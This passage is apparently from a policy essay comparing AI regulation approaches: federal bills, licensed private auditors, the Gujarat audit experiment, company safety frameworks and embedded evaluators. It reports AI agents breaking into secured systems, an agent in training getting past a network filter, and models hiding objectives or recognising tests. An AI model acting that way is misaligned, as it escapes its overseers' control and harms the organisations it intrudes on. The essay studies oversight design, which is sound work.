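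| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill (2025) | Developers of the most advanced models must submit them for testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that deploy without complying | Department of Energy |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Development pauses until new rules exist, after which each advanced system needs approval | Up to 20 years in prison for some violations | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
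| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut their systems down | The government can order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security |

The Sanders–Casar bill goes furthest, because it would also permanently ban "superintelligence". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents entered secured systems in July. Unless a system has to meet several of the criteria at once, the bill might therefore ban existing models, and the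 new department would begin with a dispute over the definition of "superintelligence".

The kill switch bill is more modest and easier to defend, since a developer that can't shut down its own system shouldn't be running it. But the bill would have done little in July, because OpenAI could shut its agents down but did not know for nine days that it needed to. An official with the same power could not have acted until someone reported the problem.

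The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such bills. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. To pass a licensing law that Trump opposed, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Their future committee leaders also disagree about whether to create a special panel on AI, which would take work away from existing committees. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

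### Capture, politics and the courts

*Certified Safe* supports its aviation model by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the aircraft and left much of the work to Boeing's own employees, who knew the design best. A congressional inquiry later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient.

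An AI agency would face the same temptation, since the developer's engineers will usually know a model better than anyone else. The R Street Institute adds that capture can hurt competitors, because large companies can afford requirements that would ruin a small one. Tutt accepts that giving one agency broad powers increases the danger of capture, but thinks the alternative is more likely to be incoherence and inaction. Sharing responsibility between two agencies could help, since a company would have to win over both.

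Agencies can also serve the government of the day too closely. Tutt took the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as his model, partly because the president could not easily dismiss its director. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will, and in February 2025 an acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work. Voters need some political control over agencies to have a say, but a president who can remove the head of an AI agency over a single decision can in effect make that decision.

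American courts have also become more willing to overrule agencies. For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. The case concerned herring boats that had to carry government-approved observers. The law did not clearly state whether the agency could make the boats' owners pay for the observers. The same dispute could arise if Congress let an agency place inspectors inside AI companies without saying who must pay for them.

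The ruling matters less for technical findings, because courts still give weight to an agency's judgement of the facts, such as whether a model failed a test. Congress can also expressly leave a decision to an agency, or use words such as "reasonable" that give the agency discretion. Tutt wanted an agency with a broad mandate to keep "unacceptably dangerous" algorithms off the market. A court might let the agency judge what is unacceptable, but would probably decide for itself what counts as an algorithm. The competence objection therefore still partly applies after delegation, since legislators must foresee which words will be disputed and state who may interpret them.

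### An international inspectorate

No national agency can inspect a model trained in a country that refuses to cooperate. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful systems might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. That agency cannot punish states itself, but it can report violations to the UN Security Council. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which EU leaders were asked to support in the letter Uuk describes. Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, and, if the owners agreed, check what their chips are doing. Checking the models would be much harder, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it in hours, while uranium has to be mined and enriched. An inspectorate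 would also need the consent of the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models.

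## Private auditors licensed by the state

A government that can't hire enough people who understand frontier models could license private firms with that expertise to check AI systems against set requirements. Such a firm is called an independent verification organisation (IVO). Several American states passed laws on private AI auditors in 2026. These laws adopt part of a more ambitious idea, in which private firms would also do most of the regulating.

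### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator. For the ambulance software, the scheme might work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, no more than one caller in 10,000 may suffer lasting harm because the software ranked them too low.
2. Private firms develop ways to achieve it. One might inspect the software's training data, while another compares each ranking with what later happened to the patient.
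3. The government tests the firms' methods and licenses those that can achieve the outcome.
4. The ambulance company must sign a contract with a licensed firm. It can choose the cheapest or the least disruptive, and switch later.
5. The chosen firm writes rules for the company, monitors it, and collects fines if the government has authorised them.
6. The government keeps checking the results, perhaps on a random sample of calls. If a firm's clients keep missing the target, the government can restrict, suspend or revoke its licence.

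Hadfield and Clark largely accept the competence objection. They think politicians, officials and judges can't understand most AI systems well enough to write detailed rules for them. In their scheme, a legislator has to decide how many harmed callers are too many, but doesn't need to know how a ranking model works. Auditors with better or cheaper monitoring tools would win more customers, so private investors would have a reason to fund new tools. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would invent such tools even if they could recruit the engineers.

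The scheme is also meant to stop engineers making moral choices on everyone's behalf. Many governments leave the details of AI rules to standards organisations, whose committees consist mostly of industry experts. That works for screw threads and steam boilers, but these organisations have also published a standard on bias, which involves moral choices. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies. In a regulatory market, elected governments would decide how much risk or discrimination to accept, and the private regulators would work out how to stay within that limit.

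### What the legislature must still decide

A legislature would still have to decide which systems need a regulator, what firms must do to keep a licence, and how large a share of the market one firm may hold. It would also have to pay for enough government staff to check the results. Hadfield and Clark expect this to be easier than regulating companies directly, because the government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

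Choosing the outcome is harder. Private regulators would compete to enforce a bad target, such as a short average wait, just as they would a good one.

Outcomes are also a poor measure of how well a regulator prevents rare harm. Suppose the clients of a good regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a bad one have a 1% chance. After ten years, 99% of the good regulators will have a clean record, but so will 90% of the bad ones. To tell them apart, a government would have to judge their methods, which would require the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

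Frontier models are also a difficult case because few companies build them. Hadfield and Clark admit that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may be too little business to support competing regulators. They suggest that regulators could work in many countries, with each government licensing those it trusts. This would help with widely sold products such as face recognition software, but less with frontier models, because the same few developers already sell them around the world.

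When they wrote the paper, Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI, and Clark was a founder of Anthropic. Both companies would be customers in this market and would benefit from being able to choose their regulator. That is a reason to look closely at the effects of letting companies choose, though it doesn't refute the argument.

### The American laws

No American law sets up a full regulatory market. An IVO checks a system and reports what it finds, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would also write rules and impose penalties. The table shows the main laws and bills.

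| Law or bill | Companies covered | Auditor | Risks | Compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Any company that wants an assessment | IVOs with a state designation | Risks of an AI system or model | No |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | Companies that commission an audit of compliance with state law | Auditors on a state register | Depends on the law in question | Auditors must register, but companies need not have an audit |
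| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Companies that volunteer | Up to five approved IVOs | Risks and harms that the state specifies | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large frontier developers | Competent and financially independent auditors, with no licence | Catastrophic risks | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Federal draft (June 2026) | Frontier developers | IVOs with a federal licence | Catastrophic risks | Not in force; would provide for audits twice a year |
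| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced July 2026) | The largest frontier developers | IVOs with a federal licence | Catastrophic risks | Not in force; would require assessments every six months |

California's two laws create two levels of auditor. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register. The main conditions, according to Mondaq, are that auditors can't review their own earlier work or have an interest that would be expected to impair their objectivity, and that former employees of a company can't audit anything they had material responsibility for there until a year after they leave. Auditors who show the state that they can assess the risks of AI can get the additional title of IVO.

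GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any company to hire an IVO. The main incentive is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. But an audit that revealed a fault the company then ignored could help the person suing.

After the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom moved to speed up the process with an order on 18 September. It gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the auditor register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asks for expert advice on stronger laws. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026)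 reports that in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four experts, including Hadfield. Their recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go much further than SB 813. The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state could also revoke an auditor's licence for lack of independence or expertise. Legislators cannot introduce bills based on these proposals until 7 December.

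Connecticut is trying the idea on a small scale. Its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, and a company that passes their checks can use the result as evidence in civil cases. Illinois requires audits but hasn't said who decides whether an auditor is competent. Virginia has only commissioned a study, and Ohio is considering a bill under which each IVO would choose the risks it assesses.

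The federal bills are closer to a regulatory market. Under the June draft, CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have licensed most IVOs. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection is a bad idea if Hadfield and Clark are right that protection from liability was one reason credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade the safety of investments, failed so badly in the 2008 financial crisis.

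The FRONTIER AI Act would create an under secretary of commerce to license the independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. An audit under this bill could therefore lead directly to government action.

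### Catastrophic risks and everyday harm

All the compulsory audits in the table concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus because it leaves out AI's more common harms. None of these laws would have required an audit of the ambulance software. Kalkar and colleagues argue that whether a model needs an audit depends on how people use it. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent check.

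Kalkar and colleagues also suspect that the focus suits developers. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest too, because they belong to organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, and a broader audit requirement would bring evaluators more work.

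Legislatures have good reason to require audits of frontier developers first, because a catastrophe can't be undone and a few large companies are much easier to audit than every business that uses AI. But the best-documented cases of mass harm so far come from ordinary systems such as Robodebt, and auditing only frontier models may not prevent harm of that kind.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

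Under SB 813, a company may choose its independent verification organization (IVO) and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule bars a company from paying more for a favorable result, but an IVO may still be lenient so that the company will hire it again.

Banks had the same kind of choice before the 2008 financial crisis. They paid rating agencies to grade bundles of mortgages, and if one agency refused the top grade, a bank could take its business to another. Many risky bundles received top grades, and investors relied on them until the housing market collapsed.

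The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state's regulator. The regulator approved the auditors and could bar them for false reports, but the plants chose and paid them.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, while the others continued as before. The new system made several changes:

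- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose a lenient one.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random fifth of the plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, apparently because they could no longer expect a clean report if they exceeded the limit.

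Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the incentives, rather than a few bad firms, were the main cause of dishonest reports. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than an assessment of an AI model. If two AI auditors disagree, one may be lenient, or they may have used different tests. Repeat checks would therefore work best for AI audits with a clear procedure, such as counting how often hiring software rejects qualified women.

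Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for IVOs. Companies would have to pay into a common fund. An administrator independent of both the companies and the auditors would choose an IVO for each assessment and pay it as it completed each stage of the work, whatever it found. A company could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the company nor the first auditor could block. IVOs couldn't sell a company advice on fixing the faults they found.

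The compulsory fee has precedents. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of their products. Public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors, but these companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A fund that assigned auditors to AI companies would therefore go further than the United States has gone in financial auditing.

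California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning the auditors, too. But auditors may depend on developers for more than money. Rif Saurous, of the nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers keep working with them. A central fund would not remove that pressure if auditors still needed a developer's permission to see its models, so the law would also have to guarantee access.

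Hadfield and Clark offer other answers to the worry that companies will shop for lenient regulators. A regulator has a reason to expose rivals that cheat, because those rivals are taking its customers. Governments can compare the regulators' results and revoke licences. Public agencies, too, can fall under the influence of the companies they regulate. These are fair points, but the Gujarat regulator already had the power to remove auditors, and most reports were still wrong until the auditors' incentives changed.

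### Boeing's 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because many of the people who checked the aircraft were Boeing employees. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers, even though they were supposed to represent the FAA.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing therefore added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the angle was too steep. The program relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on both flights that crashed.

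In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the program activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but it found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

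Hadfield and Clark blame the FAA's underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had criticised before the crashes. They rightly conclude that governments must pay for enough supervision. But the FAA also lacked the crucial result of the simulator test, which only Boeing's people had, and more inspectors would have helped only if they had found it.

Licensed IVOs would not be employees of the companies they check, so the MAX is stronger evidence against self-certification than against IVOs. It is more relevant to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and may come to share its outlook. Congress kept the system after the crashes, since the FAA could hardly have replaced all of Boeing's expertise. But it gave the FAA more control over who may represent the agency, and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with those representatives' work.

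### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest experience with mandatory AI audits for an everyday use. The city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, since July 2023. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

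The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although the practice might violate other discrimination laws. The audit also doesn't test whether the software can distinguish good applicants from bad ones.

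In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. It isn't clear how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs didn't help enough with decisions for the law to apply. The law leaves that judgement to employers, and outsiders usually can't check it.

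In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city was enforcing the law. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Complaints are likely to be rare because an applicant rejected by a program may not know that the program exists.

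The law shows that when audits are compulsory, someone has to find out who must have one. This is fairly easy for frontier developers, who are few and well known. It would be much more work if audits covered everyday uses, as Kalkar and colleagues want. A public register of the systems that employers and government agencies use would help, because an enforcement officer could check it for missing audits without waiting for a complaint.

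### What tests of behaviour can prove

Even an honest auditor can only report what the available tests show. Most tests of advanced AI are behavioural, meaning the auditor gives the model tasks or questions and examines its answers. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such tests suit some safety claims and not others. For example, they can show that a model is able to break into a computer, or that it makes more errors about one group of people than another, but not that it has no hidden objective.

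The difficulty is that a model with a hidden objective might behave well during a test and pursue the objective later. Its test results would then look exactly like those of a safe model. Suppose there is a chance p that a model has a hidden objective, and a chance h that such a model passes the test anyway. If a model without one always passes, then the chance that a model that has passed still has a hidden objective is

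ph / (ph + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and the test catches four out of five such models, passing it reduces the chance to about 2%. But if the models can always hide their objective, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the auditor runs. Auditors don't know h, but Seth and Sankarapu cite evidence that models from several developers can sometimes tell a test from real use, so h may be high for some of them.

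Looking inside the model could help. A linear probe is a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in the model's internal activity, such as those that accompany a deliberate lie. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These are good results, but if lies are rare, most flagged answers will still be honest. With 100 lies in a million answers, such a probe would flag about 10,000 honest answers and at most 100 lies.

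Probes have only been tested on certain kinds of deception, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that methods for looking inside models aren't yet mature enough to prove that a model is safe. Auditors also usually lack the access these methods require. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside testers this access voluntarily, in a trial. They also want laws to state how far behavioural tests can be relied on.

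Ordinary audits can still reveal a dangerous ability, and Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural evidence is often adequate for moderate risks. But a law could do harm if it let a developer present a good test result as proof that its model has no hidden objective, because customers and officials might then take fewer precautions.

### Access and time

Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited what outside evaluators can see and given them very little time. An evaluator may need the developer's training methods, test records and interviews with staff. To judge a system in use, it also needs complaints and records from the deployer, who may never have collected them. The deployer may also lack the developer's data. In Michigan, the unemployment agency depended on an outside contractor for data from its system and couldn't give the state's Auditor General complete and credible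 information.

Kalkar and colleagues would require the IVO to state in advance what it wants to find out and what evidence it needs. The body that licenses IVOs would check that the request was proportionate. If a company objected, it would have to offer an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would decide. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, so auditors would work under confidentiality agreements and could lose their status for leaking information. The public would receive a shorter report listing the version tested, the use it was tested for, and what the auditor could not examine.

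Audits also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. If each audit covered only one version, annual audits would examine about one model in six, and audits every six months about one in three. An audit of how the company tests all its models would stay current for longer but reveal less about any one model. Kalkar and colleagues want checks to continue after release, using records of incidents and real use.

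More audits would require more auditors, and few people are qualified. Many of them share professional and social circles with the staff of frontier developers and have similar ideas about which risks matter, so several licensed firms might overlook the same danger. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that audit teams also include people who know the setting in which a system will operate. For example, a dispatcher might think to ask what happens to a heart patient forty minutes out of town, which an expert on frontier models could easily miss.

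Kalkar and colleagues would let an auditor report that it lacks enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not obtain a pass by withholding information. A government or a customer could then treat the missing evidence as a reason to wait. Under California's current law, a developer that expected such a report could choose not to commission an audit.

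## Company self-regulation and liability in court

A developer that can decline an audit can usually also decide for itself when a model is ready for release. Some people think this arrangement is roughly right, as long as courts make the developer pay when it judges badly.

### What developers know and what they gain

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they can act on that knowledge within hours. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, without needing a hearing or court order. In July 2026, only their developer could have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers also suffer from their failures, because customers can leave and victims can sue.

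But a developer bears only part of the harm it risks. Suppose it could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping the last tests and releasing a model three months early. Skipping them adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The company's expected loss is $100 million, so it expects to gain $900 million overall by releasing early. Everyone else's expected loss is $2 billion, twice the company's extra earnings.

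Competition adds to the temptation because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Waiting also hardly makes the public safer if the competitor's model is just as dangerous. Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that the companies see a good chance that human life ends if they succeed in building superintelligence, and he compared this to Russian roulette. Most of the people exposed to that risk would receive none of the companies' profit.

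### Safety frameworks

The leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what each company will do about them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which extra precautions become necessary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

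Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. On 1 September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

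Crossing a threshold therefore commits the company to taking precautions, but not necessarily to stopping. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the precautions are good enough, and it can also rewrite the framework.

### Who can overrule management

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and makes a recommendation to management, which decides. The Safety and Security Committee can then overrule management and halt a release. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and can remove the company's directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee's powers, so those powers no longer depend only on the company's goodwill.

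The committee still depends on management for most of its information, and many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Even a clear legal power can be hard to use. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

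The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or elect new ones. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February dropped the company's most important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but it means a single company's promise to stop is least reliable when a competitor is close behind, which is also when companies are most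 tempted to cut corners.

Yet both companies stopped some of their work later that year without being ordered to by a regulator. After learning that its models had broken into real organisations, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

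On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Within days, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

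The shelved release is the best of this evidence for self-regulation, because the company apparently gave up a product after its own tests, whereas the pauses followed incidents. A critic could reply that the company may have had a commercial motive, since a model that doesn't stay within its limits is also hard to sell.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anyone could compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy, but the public knows about the pauses mainly from the companies. Even the reason for OpenAI's September pause is unclear. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, said the chatbot incident triggered it, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Without the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how dangerous it was or whether OpenAI has released other models with similar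 results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. They are outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

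The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Under one proposal, company employees would watch the evaluators at work.

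Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. In its principles for outside assessment, OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is reasonable for a security hole that a criminal could exploit, but needing time for a fix would be a bad reason to delay reporting that a model has a dangerous tendency the company can't yet correct.

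Anthropic has since given METR much of what Amodei promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic may remove limited kinds of information only, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

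METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, make narrow assessments and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had called in an open letter for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

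METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider could hardly have made this judgement without access to private data.

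Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still can't restrain Anthropic, because the company can withdraw any authority it grants. He also notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The November review weakens the suspicion that METR would simply approve Anthropic's claims, but not the objection about authority, because Anthropic can carry on even if METR tells the public that a threshold may have been crossed.

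OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four evaluators.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will study | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may interview |
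| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | No publication of results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. If an OpenAI employee tells them something important, they can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. But they may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits their conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that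 it expects to deepen access over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access, which lasts six weeks from early December, is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

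One term of the Transluce agreement is worth copying. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. The committee will therefore hear from Transluce as well as from management.

Evaluators may also hold back without any formal restriction. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and edited their report on the Hugging Face attack. They said they stood by their findings and had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the information OpenAI redacted.

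### Laws that make promises public

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

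The law lets each developer decide how strict its framework is. A developer breaks the law if it publishes a demanding framework and ignores it, but may easily comply with a vague one, so companies have a reason to promise less. Still, once the promises are public, journalists and customers can compare them, and employees know when their company is breaking its own rules.

The definition of an incident also has a large gap, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the developer would have to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

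New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Both states therefore leave release decisions to developers but require them to explain those decisions.

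### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord that describes a system of self-regulation. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, and have outside auditors check it again. An independent committee of the company's board would then review the results and see that the company fixed any faults. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

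On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which is now discussing the accord with the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by early February.

The companies met members of the force on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Each company will apparently hire its own auditor, an arrangement that produced mostly false reports in Gujarat's pollution audits.

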